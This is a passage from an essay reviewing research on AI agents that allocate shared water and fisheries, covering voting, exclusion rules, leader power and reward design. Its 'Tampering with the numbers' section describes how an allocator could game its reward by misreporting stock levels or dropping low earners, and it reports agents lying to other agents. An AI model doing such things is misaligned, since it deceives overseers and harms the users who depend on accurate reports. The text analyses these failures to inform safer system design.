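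A fine can deter a person because she remembers it and wants to avoid another. A delegate may start each day with no record of yesterday's fine, and even an agent that has one may not act on it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a contribution game with small Qwen 2.5 models. Human players' contributions in such games decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. These are weak models, and more capable agents may adapt much better. It still makes sense to send the penalty to the farmer or the software company, who can change the agent's instructions, and to tell the agent its new limit plainly.

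Suspending software quickly is also easier to justify. If an AI suspects a delegate of overdrawing, it can stop accepting that delegate's requests while somebody investigates, as long as the farm keeps receiving its normal share on a fixed schedule. The farmer loses some convenience, but she could lose her crop if the AI cut off her supply on the same evidence.

Software can leave better evidence of intent than people do. A delegate's instructions may show that its farmer told it to ignore the limit, which makes her the defector, or that she told it to obey and the software misread the meter. The district could require delegates to keep these records and open them only after a suspected violation. It should give much less weight to other agents' claims about a user's motives. When Ng and Shen tried to sabotage their mediated market, their most effective attack reduced honest agents' benefit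 by 13 per cent. It combined decoy offers with messages that cited real trades and added accusations nobody could check.

Two other differences affect how an allocator should count violations. If thirty farms use the same delegate and all overdraw on the day of an update, the district has one fault to fix, and the company that caused it should be held responsible. A delegate can also come back under a new name with a clean record and get a first warning each time, so the history of violations should stay with the farm's water account, whichever software operates the gate.

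## Who sets the rules, and who may be excluded when there is not enough

Somebody must decide how much water a farmer may take before an allocator can tell her that she has taken too much. The farmers might decide this themselves, or the irrigation district, a government or the AI might decide it for them. Who decides matters most in a severe drought, when the rule may determine who gets no water.

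### Applying a rule the AI thinks is worse

Suppose ten farms have voted to share a shortage equally, and their allocator calculates that another division would grow 15 per cent more food. The case for applying the farms' rule anyway is that the farmers know their own land, that people are more likely to obey rules they chose, and that anyone who has to live under a rule deserves a say in it.

Local knowledge is probably the weakest of these reasons. A farmer knows which of her fields floods, but an AI with good sensors may have better data than she does on how fast the aquifer refills. That is a reason for them to share information, but it doesn't settle who should decide. The 15 per cent is less certain, though, because the calculation leaves out whatever the sensors can't measure.

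The farmers have a right to a say in the rule because they will lose their crops if it fails, even if the AI is better at forecasting. If the AI could override their vote whenever it predicted a better harvest, they could not correct it when it was wrong. But the village downstream and whoever farms there in thirty years also have to live with the rule, so the same reasoning counts against letting the ten farmers decide everything.

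*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites a study by Pranab Bardhan that found farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules they had made themselves. But groups able to agree on a rule may be more cooperative to begin with.

### The same fine, chosen or imposed

Dal Bó and colleagues designed an experiment to get around that problem. They put 276 students into groups of four and formed new pairs within each group every round. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player 10.

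After ten rounds, the players voted on a fine that would cut a lone defector's earnings from 60 to 48. With the fine, a player earned more by cooperating if her partner also cooperated, but cooperating was the better choice only if she was at least 94 per cent sure that her partner would. A computer then chose at random whether to follow the group's vote or to ignore it and decide on the fine by chance, and it told the players which it had done. The researchers could therefore compare players who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had imposed it.

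| Share cooperating in the first round with the fine | Fine chosen by vote | Fine imposed by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

The researchers estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 40 per cent more when the group had chosen it. Among its supporters, the difference lasted for all ten remaining rounds. Players also learn from a successful vote that others support the fine, but the researchers' analysis suggests that this does not explain the effect.

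The benefit may be limited to situations where people depend on one another. *The Democracy Effect* confirms the result with a different statistical method, but reports no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. A shared reservoir is more like the first experiment, because one farmer's restraint does much more good if the others hold back too.

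But a vote doesn't guarantee a good rule. Forty-seven per cent of the students voted against the fine, although it would have made cooperation easier to sustain. Students who did better on a test of strategic thinking were more likely to support it. Dal Bó reviewed such experiments and reports that support for efficient rules may depend on how well people understand the situation. An allocator could help by showing farmers what each proposed rule would have done in past droughts and then leaving the vote to them.

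### A weakly enforced rule from outside

The Colombian villagers who faced an official limit on harvesting took more from the forest than those who could talk to each other. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999), an early version of that study, describes how this happened round by round. Each of the eight villagers in a group chose to spend between zero and eight months a year collecting firewood. Collecting more caused soil erosion that spoiled everyone's water. The group would earn the most if each person spent one month, but purely selfish players would each spend six.

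Before any rule, the villagers averaged a little over four months. Five groups were then limited to one month. Each extra month carried a fine of 100 points, but inspections were so rare that the fine averaged only about 6 points per extra month. In the first round with the limit, the average fell below two months. By the last three rounds it was back up to 4.13 months, and the villagers earned 366 points a round after fines, down from 403 just before the limit. Nine other groups could talk to each other instead of facing a limit, and their average fell from 4.39 months to 3.53 and stayed low.

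Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the limit crowded out people's concern for each other. Just before the limit, villagers were spending about 3.5 months less on firewood than would have been best for them individually, but by the end the difference was only 1.7 months. Ostrom's *Crowding out Citizenship* (2000) raised a related objection to policies that presume outside authorities must solve every such problem.

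Five groups is a small sample, and one of them became more cooperative under the limit, finishing with 641 points a round while the other four averaged 296. The experiment also didn't test the same limit with strict enforcement, or after a vote by the villagers. It is therefore evidence against weakly enforced rules from outside, and an AI with a meter on every gate would be a strong enforcer. The danger is greater where the AI can measure only part of what people take, as with farmers who also have private wells, because a limit that nobody agreed to and the AI can't enforce might be worse than no limit.

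### When the users' own rule does the harm

Users can also vote for a rule that harms some of them. The reservoir has 50 units of water, and its five users want 5, 10, 10, 15 and 30. The two largest farms and one small farm together want 55 units. Those three could outvote the other two users, take all the water and leave the household with nothing to drink.

Later users, who have no vote, are even easier to ignore. If the five fishers on the lake all plan to retire next year, they might all vote to take every fish. Voting protected later groups in Hauser and colleagues' game, but only because most players were willing to leave something behind.

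A group may also make rules too weak to do any good. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that language-model agents agreed on with rules that an outside program evolved for them. In a game about contributing to a shared project, one group of agents settled on a minimum contribution of 1 per cent of each player's wealth. The program's rule required agents to pay a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. The paper attributes the difference to groups' reluctance to make laws that punish their own members. The program's rule isn't necessarily good for people, since fines between users often cost a group more than they achieve.

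It is probably best for users to make the ordinary rules within a few limits that a simple majority can't remove, including the household minimum and a minimum stock. A charter or a law could set these limits, provided that the downstream village helped write it and somebody represented later users.

If the farmers pass a rule that breaks one of these limits, the allocator should refuse to apply it, tell everyone why and refer the matter to a court or regulator, without substituting a rule of its own. It should refuse a rule that would cut off a household's drinking water, for example, but shouldn't refuse one just because it would reduce the harvest by 15 per cent.

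### Elected leaders and rulers who can take everything

Users could elect a leader instead of voting on every rule. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding elections to GovSim. Four of the eight agents in a group were candidates, with attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the candidates proposed policies and the other four agents voted. The winner opened the discussion and reported on the catch, but every agent still chose its own harvest.

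The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than groups with no leader, and their resource lasted 128.6 per cent longer. Compared with groups that had a permanent leader, they harvested 16.7 per cent more and their resource lasted 35.5 per cent longer. Voters usually chose group-minded leaders, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

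Some of this improvement may come from the mix of agents rather than from elections. The groups without leaders consisted entirely of neutral agents, whereas the groups with elections usually included one or two altruists, who took few fish whoever won. Among groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest, those with a permanent leader who cared about the group did best. The resource survived in 90 per cent of their runs, compared with 63 per cent under elected leaders, and the agents' harvests were more equal. Groups with a permanent competitive leader never survived. Elections are therefore useful mainly because they let a group avoid or replace a bad leader, which matters a good deal when nobody can be sure of a candidate's character in advance.

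The agent that could take everything left in Borah's game is a much more dangerous kind of leader. The paper calls it a "king" and also tests a "boss", which also moves last but, like the other agents, can take at most $30 a round. In another version, the king also tells the others how much the pool holds, and may lie. The experiment copies one with 280 people in groups of four, in which unequal power also led to more overuse. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

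| Model | Equal powers | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the study's eleven models, survival fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie. GPT-5's results are the most interesting for designing an allocator, because its groups always survived when the leader had a limit and never did without one. Knowing the truth did little to help the other agents, who had no way to discuss the problem, penalise the king or choose a new one. In a separate test, o4-mini correctly judged every announcement about the size of the pool, but its groups still lasted only 1.2 rounds on average with a king who might lie.

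An allocator is more like the king than the elected leader, because it controls the gates and may be the only source of readings. There should be a fixed limit on how much water its operator can use, and the users should have an independent gauge on the reservoir and a way to replace the allocator.

### Agents that wrote their own laws

Besides the groups that could only fish and talk, Rehm ran groups that could also make binding rules. In this experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, an agent that couldn't get the 7 tons it needed each round still dropped out for good, which the paper calls starvation. After each harvest, the agents held a discussion, and any of them could propose a law written as a short computer program. A law could limit catches, set penalties, move savings between agents, spend from a shared treasury or remove a member.

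The system first tested each law on a copy of the game, and the author could fix any errors. The other agents then saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority voted for it, the law ran automatically every round until the group changed it.

When the lake could supply more than the five agents needed, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving was 75.0 per cent with laws and 52.5 per cent without them. Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, and after correcting for that, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.211). When the lake could supply only just enough for everyone, the rate was 5 per cent with or without laws.

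In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a round, enough for four agents but not five. Each row of the table covers 40 runs, five for each of the eight models. In the last column, a run in which the lake collapsed counts as zero.

| Arrangement on the shrunken lake | Runs in which nobody starved | Average number of agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0% | 0.45 |
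| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Majority vote, 100 tons in reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| One agent makes the laws | 15.0% | 0.47 |

An agent that the group removes doesn't count as starving, so two arrangements with the same success rate can treat their members differently. All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning removed somebody, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with a reserve kept all five members. Groups with a single ruler did better than groups that voted, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.062), and four of the six successes under a ruler came from one model. The game's rules also prevented anyone from removing the ruler.

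The reserve should have been enough for every group, since the lake was 7 tons short each round and 100 tons could cover that for 14 rounds. But the agents had to pass a law before anyone could use the reserve. Five of the eight models never had a successful run, while Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded every time.

Groups without a reserve often proposed removing members but rarely removed any. In the ordinary runs with voting, across all three lakes, only 1.6 per cent of proposals to remove a named agent immediately passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of catch limits. Rehm treats this as the main reason the groups failed. Some of the refusals look sensible, though. Removing one agent early would have been enough, but on the shrunken lake 91 of the 118 proposals that named somebody would have removed at least two at once.

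The one successful run with ordinary voting does little to recommend the method. The agents voted three to two for a law that removed four of the five members, including the agent that wrote it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. This left one agent with sole use of a lake that could have fed four once it recovered.

### How the wording of a ballot changed the vote

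Rehm then tested the voting separately by taking a law from one of the runs and showing it to agents in different ways. When the stock fell to a certain level, the law cut everyone's catch to the minimum and removed any agent that had too little to survive. In one version, the stock was already below that level, so the ballot named an agent that the law would remove at once. In another, the removal would happen only if the stock fell to 10 tons, so the ballot showed no immediate effects.

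Agents cast 8.3 per cent of their votes for the law when it removed a named agent at once and 54.7 per cent when the removal came later. Most agents understood what the later version would do, since two-thirds mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate version all 60 times and accepted the later one all 60 times.

A follow-up test separated the effect of the name from the effect of the delay.

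| Votes in favour | Removal now | Removal later |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot names the agent | 9.3% | 33.0% |
| Ballot doesn't name the agent | 15.0% | 55.0% |

The delay mattered more than the name, which mattered mainly when it was the voter's own. In a law that acted later, naming the voter cut support by 39 points, while naming another agent cut it by only about 5.

Part of the effect of delay is reasonable, because a law that removes somebody only if the stock falls to 10 tons may never remove anyone and is therefore milder. But when the lake was too small for five agents, they approved the later removal about as often as a matching law that helped the weakest agent instead, so the prospect of a future removal apparently did not reduce their support.

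In another set of ballots, Rehm put a note in front of a law that removed one named agent. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time without a note, 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with one about self-interest. Each note was a short paragraph, although the paper's summary attributes the difference to a single sentence. Besides reminding agents to care about each other, the note about duty praised the removal of members and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded.

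When another note said that the group could remove an agent only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, support for a law removing another agent fell from 50 to 22.5 per cent. The law met none of these conditions, so the agents who still voted for it ignored the stated procedure. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive cut support by only 10 points.

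Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of these ballots, regardless of the note. An agent's statement that it has considered the ethics is therefore weak evidence of how it will vote.

### Deciding who goes without

An AI should not decide on its own to exclude someone from water she needs. The people who write its prompt could change its answer a great deal, perhaps unintentionally, without changing any facts about the drought. The evidence for this comes from votes by simulated fishers, and stronger models may be less easily swayed by wording. Before relying on an AI's advice, a district could describe the same shortage to it in several ways and check whether its recommendation changes. The AI can still calculate how many farms the supply can support and what they would lose under each option.

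Rehm's game also makes exclusion look more necessary than it usually is. Dividing 28 tons equally gives each agent 5.6, which is less than the 7 it needs, so equal shares would eventually starve all five. Real users can often get by on less for a season or meet their needs another way. Once households have their minimum, a district can reduce what it supplies to crops. If half the normal supply would kill every orchard, the farmers can pay some of their members to leave fields unplanted that year. Those members are still excluded from the water for a season, but they keep their income and can come back.

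A reserve gives people time to make such arrangements, provided that the rule for releasing it already exists. In a wet year, the farmers could agree to store part of the surplus and release it automatically when the reservoir falls below a set level. If they waited until a drought began to agree on the release rule, they could end up like some of Rehm's agents, who never managed to use fish they already had.

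They should also agree on any rule for exclusion before a drought, when nobody knows who will need protection and everyone therefore has a reason to choose a fair rule. But the ballot tests suggest that voters may accept a harsh rule too easily if its effects seem distant. Before the vote, the district could show them which farms the rule would have cut off in each of the last five droughts, so that everyone knows if it would have been the same small farm every time.

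Someone who loses water in a shortage has usually done nothing wrong, so it makes little sense to require a violation and a warning first, as one would before excluding a user who takes too much. She needs notice, the figures behind the decision and a chance to show that they are wrong. The appeal should go to people who can overrule the allocator, since another copy of the same model might repeat the error. They should also check that the program does what the farmers voted for, because the promised lottery did not. Her household supply should continue while they decide, and the exclusion should end on a fixed date unless the users renew it.

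## Training an AI to weigh users against the resource

Even if users agree on a limit and a way to divide the harvest, someone still has to train the AI to work under those rules. In reinforcement learning, the choice of reward largely determines what the AI will protect. For example, Koster and colleagues rewarded their learned manager for the total that four players kept, so its reward did not directly depend on how the players shared that total.

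### Four objectives on one lake

A developer could choose among four objectives. In the formulas, *uᵢ*(*t*) is what user *i* gains in round *t*, and γ is the discount factor.

1. One user's gain: Σₜ γᵗ*uᵢ*(*t*)
2. Everybody's gains: Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ *uᵢ*(*t*)
3. Everybody's gains with a penalty for inequality: the second objective minus λ × inequality, where λ sets the size of the penalty
4. Everybody's gains with a hard floor: the second objective, on condition that the stock left after a harvest never falls below a set level

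Suppose the AI trains on the doubling lake, which has five fishers and starts full at 100 tons. One fisher has a better boat and makes $300 a ton, while the other four make $200. Each training run lasts two months, and later gains count as much as earlier ones. The inequality penalty is $100 for each ton of difference between the largest and smallest total catches, and the floor is 50 tons.

| Objective | Catch in month 1 | Catch in month 2 | Total for the better boat | Total for each other boat | Left in the lake |
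|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's gain | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Everybody's gains | 50 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Gains with inequality penalty | 50 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Gains with hard floor | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the first row, each fisher has her own agent, and all five take as much as they can. In the other rows, one allocator controls the whole catch. An allocator that maximizes everybody's total gains leaves fish in the lake for a month because they will double, then empties it because the run is ending. Real training runs end too, so a developer should put a value on the final stock or train the AI as if the fishing will continue, as *Kant-Q* does with GovSim's fishery.

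The inequality penalty alone gives everyone the same catch but doesn't save the lake. Adding the floor saves it, with each fisher getting 20 tons over the two months and 50 tons left in the water. The floor alone would also save the lake, but four fishers would get nothing. The floor has to be a condition the AI can't trade away. If the AI merely lost $100 for each ton below the floor, the better boat would still make $200 on that ton after the fine.

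### Tampering with the numbers

Each objective also gives the AI a reason to tamper with the numbers behind its reward. An agent that works for one fisher could tell the other agents that the lake is nearly empty, so that they leave more for her. If the reward is the average gain per user, an allocator can raise it by removing low earners from the list of users. Removing them can also reduce an inequality penalty. Suppose four fishers catch 12 tons each and the fifth catches 2. The Gini coefficient is 0.16, but it drops to zero if the fifth no longer counts as a user. An allocator that supplies its own stock readings can get around a floor of 50 tons by reporting 50 when the lake holds 40.

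Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write programs to control ten agents in simulated games, and found no such cheating in the ordinary runs. But when Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, it found five, some of which multiplied the reward by up to 59 while also improving the measures of how well the group was doing. The stock readings and the list of users should therefore come from a system the AI can't change.

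Giving the AI more than one measure during training still helps, because a single total can hide opposite mistakes. In Cleanup, one of Gallego's games, agents eat apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. Too few cleaners and too many cleaners can produce the same total reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro's revised programs scored 1.79 on average when it received only that total, and 2.75 when it also received measures such as equality and how long the apples lasted. The instructions were to maximise reward in both cases, so the extra measures helped it find the problem without becoming targets. They made almost no difference in a second game, where the total was already enough to guide improvements.

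### Agents that learn only from their own reward

In an early experiment on the first objective, DeepMind researchers simulated agents collecting apples on a grid (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*). Apples regrew faster when there were more of them nearby, and a patch stripped bare stayed bare until the game restarted. Each agent learned only from the reward for apples it collected itself.

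An agent with an orchard to itself learned to harvest sustainably, but groups of agents went through three phases. For about 900 games, the agents were clumsy and apples remained plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the orchard. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

The harvest later recovered because the agents learned to fire, more and more often, a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any one time, the apples could regrow. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it harvested sustainably in a territory after driving out the others, who depleted the apples elsewhere. Inequality also increased on maps where an agent could guard a region with a single entrance.

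Agents that share an orchard have the same reason to overharvest as the five fishers. Learning makes restraint even harder because the other agents are changing their behavior too. If an agent holds back while the others happen to be taking everything, it learns that holding back gets it less fruit.

*Kant-Q* reports the same failure on GovSim's lake. Five agents rewarded for their own catch learned to ask for an average of 48 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. Rewarding them for the group's average catch worked much better in one version, where 10 per cent of their moves in training were random. In that version, the lake lasted all year and the agents caught 113 tons on average, but they shared the catch unequally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.30.

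This result was fragile. When half of the moves in training were random, the agents learned to take almost nothing and caught 2 tons each in a year, probably because the random catches alone exceeded what the lake could replace. With 200 agents and 10 per cent random moves, the lake collapsed in the first month. An agent can learn little about its own actions from a shared reward that 199 others also affect.

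### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put a dislike of inequality into each agent's own reward. They adapted a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had used to describe people:

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0)

Here *rᵢ* is the agent's own reward, *N* is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents. The α term lowers the agent's score when others earn more than it does, which resembles envy, and the β term lowers it when others earn less, which resembles guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With α = 5, a fisher who lands 10 tons while one of the other four lands 20 scores 10 − 5 × 10/4 = −2.5. Because agents seldom collect apples at the same moment, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that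 gave recent rewards more weight.

Their apple game resembled the 2017 one, except that the beam fined the agent it hit 50 points and took 1 from the agent that fired it. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined the agents that took too much. These were in effect the same costly fines that human players imposed on each other, and they wasted a large part of the gain. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. In Cleanup, guilt worked well and envy didn't, but most of the group needed to have guilt because guilty agents are easy to exploit.

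### Learning how one's actions affect others

A different approach is to train an agent to consider how its behaviour changes what the others learn. An early method called LOLA had an agent predict its partner's next learning step and choose its own behaviour accordingly. This takes too much computation for a large language model. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a cheaper method based on an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action if its advantage for the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

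*A*₁ + βγ*PA*₂

where *A*₁ is the action's advantage for the agent, *A*₂ is its advantage for the partner, and *P* adds up the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting more. Here β sets how much weight the partner gets.

Suppose that holding back lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and that βγ is 0.5. If the agent has been doing well lately, with *P* = 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training encourages restraint. If it has been doing badly, with *P* = −2, the total is −4, so training discourages restraint. Ordinary training would discourage restraint in both cases. The agent therefore tends to learn reciprocity, being generous to partners who have treated it well and withdrawing from those who haven't. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds one such term for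 every other agent.

The method has had some success in a commons. In a seven-player apple game, five copies of the trained agent shared an orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, while no other method exceeded 0.94. The researchers chose the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

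### Language models that learned to be greedy

Language models have read a great deal about human cooperation, so they might keep cooperating where those simpler agents did not. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in three two-player games:

- The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the choices labelled A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it.
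- In Split No-Comm, players ask for shares of hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know the values.
- In Trust-and-Split, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then ask for coins. They earn the most together if they tell the truth and let the winner have all the coins.

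Copies of the same model played each other, and each learned from its own reward. Several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands honestly but still asked for every coin.

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight runs for each game. For comparison, they trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is the second of the four objectives. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

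| Trained on | With a similar agent | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum did best together, but a greedy partner could exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did somewhat less well together but were much harder to exploit. The pattern was similar in Split No-Comm, where the reciprocal agents earned 109.8 each together, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents. Against a greedy partner, they earned 82.0 to its 86.5, while an agent that always cooperated earned 68.3 to its 141.7.

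The researchers also trained new agents to beat a fixed partner. Against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, a new Qwen agent learned to lie about which hand beats which, and the larger model accepted the lies. A delegate that falsely claims the lake is nearly empty would be lying in much the same way. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent could not gain by lying and learned to cooperate.

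These results are encouraging, but two of the eight runs still ended in greed. When the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The method also requires information about how well the partner is doing, though only during training. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that a simpler method, training against a varied set of partners, was enough to produce cooperation. In Piche and colleagues' experiment, practice against older versions of the same agent was not enough alone, perhaps because those partners were too similar.

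### How ordinary post-training affects cooperation

Companies usually train a model first to predict text, then on demonstrations of good answers, and then on preferences or rewards, but not on such games. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these three stages in seven families of open models with at most 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3, Llama/Tülu 3 and Nemotron-Cascade. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

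In one of the games, each player took either a small or a large amount from a common pool, and each unit earned less as the group took more. The middle column shows the average of the results at four payoff settings. The last column covers the six games in which players chose whether to cooperate.

| Training completed | Restraint in the common-pool game, forty rounds visible | Change in cooperation when visible history grew from two rounds to forty |
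|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 65% | −1.2 points |
| Demonstrations | 31% | −8.1 points |
| Preferences or rewards | 23% | −10.9 points |

A longer history reduced cooperation in all seven families, both after the demonstrations and after the preference or reward training that followed. In six of the families, the decline was larger than it had been before the demonstrations. Most of the change had appeared by the end of the demonstrations, and the further difference after preference or reward training could be due to chance.

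In a game about giving to others, the earliest versions gave between 53 and 54 per cent of the time whatever the benefit, which looks more like near-random choice than generosity or a decision based on the payoffs. The models are also small, and the common-pool game had no stock that carried over between rounds. For a developer, the more useful result is that training unrelated to cooperation can make a model less cooperative in long interactions.

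An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests a reason. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, much of the cooperation returned. So the agents seem to have reacted to old defections, not just to having more text. An agent on a canal may therefore do better with a long record of the water level and a short record of its neighbours' offences.

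### How much the future has to count

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out how high the discount factor has to be for selfish agents to keep cooperating when defection damages the environment. In their two-player model, a player who cooperates loses *c* and gives the other player a benefit of *b*A in a healthy environment or *b*B in a degraded one. The environment is healthy in the next round if both players cooperate and degraded if either defects.

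An agent that defects once saves *c* now. If both players cooperate from then on, the only later cost is that the agent receives *b*B instead of *b*A in the next round. Cooperation is therefore stable when *c* is less than γ(*b*A − *b*B), or

γ > *c*/(*b*A − *b*B)

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5 in the healthy environment and 2 in the degraded one, the discount factor has to exceed one third. If the degraded environment instead gives a benefit of 4, the discount factor would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. An agent has little reason to protect a resource if damaging it barely affects what the agent receives.

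Larger groups are harder. Geng and colleagues also considered a game in which *k* players contribute to a shared project. The project multiplies contributions by *r*A in the healthy state and *r*B in the degraded one, and each defector adds 1/*k* to the chance of damage. Cooperation in both states is then stable only if

*k* < *r*A + γ(*r*A − *r*B)

With their values of 2.8 and 1.2, the right-hand side can't exceed 4.4 even if players don't discount the future at all, so four players can sustain cooperation but five can't. This limit applies to agents that cooperate unconditionally and can't punish, exclude or reward one another, so it doesn't rule out cooperation among five fishers with rules. But a developer can't rely on a high discount factor alone to sustain cooperation.

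In the two-player model, cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and a group that starts out defecting may keep defecting. Random variation in what they experienced during training helped Geng and colleagues' simulated agents escape mutual defection, but a real fishery can't run thousands of trials while its agents learn to cooperate.

### Training, prompts and built-in limits

A prompt is the easiest way to encourage restraint. In *COOPSHIFT*'s common-pool game, models held back 43.9 per cent of the time when they read that the current round was the last. The figure rose to 59.0 per cent when they read instead that another round was 99 per cent likely, that others would see their actions, and that they should aim for long-run points. But the same change had almost no effect on contributions to a shared project. Similarly, Piche and colleagues' prompts for reciprocity worked in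 the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two games about dividing items. GovSim's universalization note was more effective, but it included the limit. Anyone who can write a delegate's prompt can also leave such a note out.

Training is harder for a farmer to undo than a prompt, and it can shape behaviour the prompt doesn't mention. Its results are also less predictable (two of the eight runs were greedy), and later training can change them. When Liu, Du and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven stages, a late round of training made it more cooperative overall, but longer histories still reduced its cooperation more than they had at the start. A developer who trains a model to take less therefore has to test it again after every update.

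A built-in limit, such as a cap on what each canal gate lets through, works regardless of the model's training. But someone has to enact it, and Rehm's agents often failed to do so. A limit also can't make a delegate tell the truth about the stock or propose a fair deal in a drought.

For most shared resources, it is probably best to protect the stock with a limit outside the model and train the model for honesty and negotiation. The prompt is a good place for facts that change, such as this month's stock and quota.

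### From games to a real resource

None of these training studies put an agent in charge of a real fishery or canal, so the evidence is mostly of transfer between games. In the clearest example, *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in that game and three others it had not been trained on. But 98 per cent of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned a general habit of cooperating as well as how to think ahead.

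Managing a shared resource is harder when the rules are unfamiliar, and current models do poorly at it. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five identical agents in an orchard where the value and regrowth of apples depended on their colour and ripeness in ways the agents had to discover. The eight models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. The agents couldn't communicate, but they could keep notes over five attempts at the same orchard. Every group eventually stripped the orchard, although the strongest model wrote about the conflict between individual and group interests in its notes.

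That result is limited because each model played only three orchards. The apples also came back at the start of every attempt, so the agents lost little by stripping the trees near the end. And nobody had trained these models specifically to protect a commons. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a model that can explain overfishing will avoid it.

Koster and colleagues' manager, which learned on simulated players and then worked with human ones, is the closest to a practical success. But it managed an imaginary pool with known rules, whereas a fishery's stock is uncertain and may take years to recover. An agent that learned restraint in a game where overuse empties the lake within a month may not recognise a decline that takes a decade.

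### Whether others can exploit a restrained agent

An agent that always holds back is easy to exploit. Agents trained on the sum of rewards lost heavily to greedy partners, and Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents had the same weakness. *Kant-Q*'s universalizing learner has no way to detect or punish an agent that takes more than the others. In *OpenSocialJax*, one cooperative agent in a mixed group kept a shared river clean, which lowered its own score. One cooperative agent could not prevent collapse in the orchard, where the others could take what it left.

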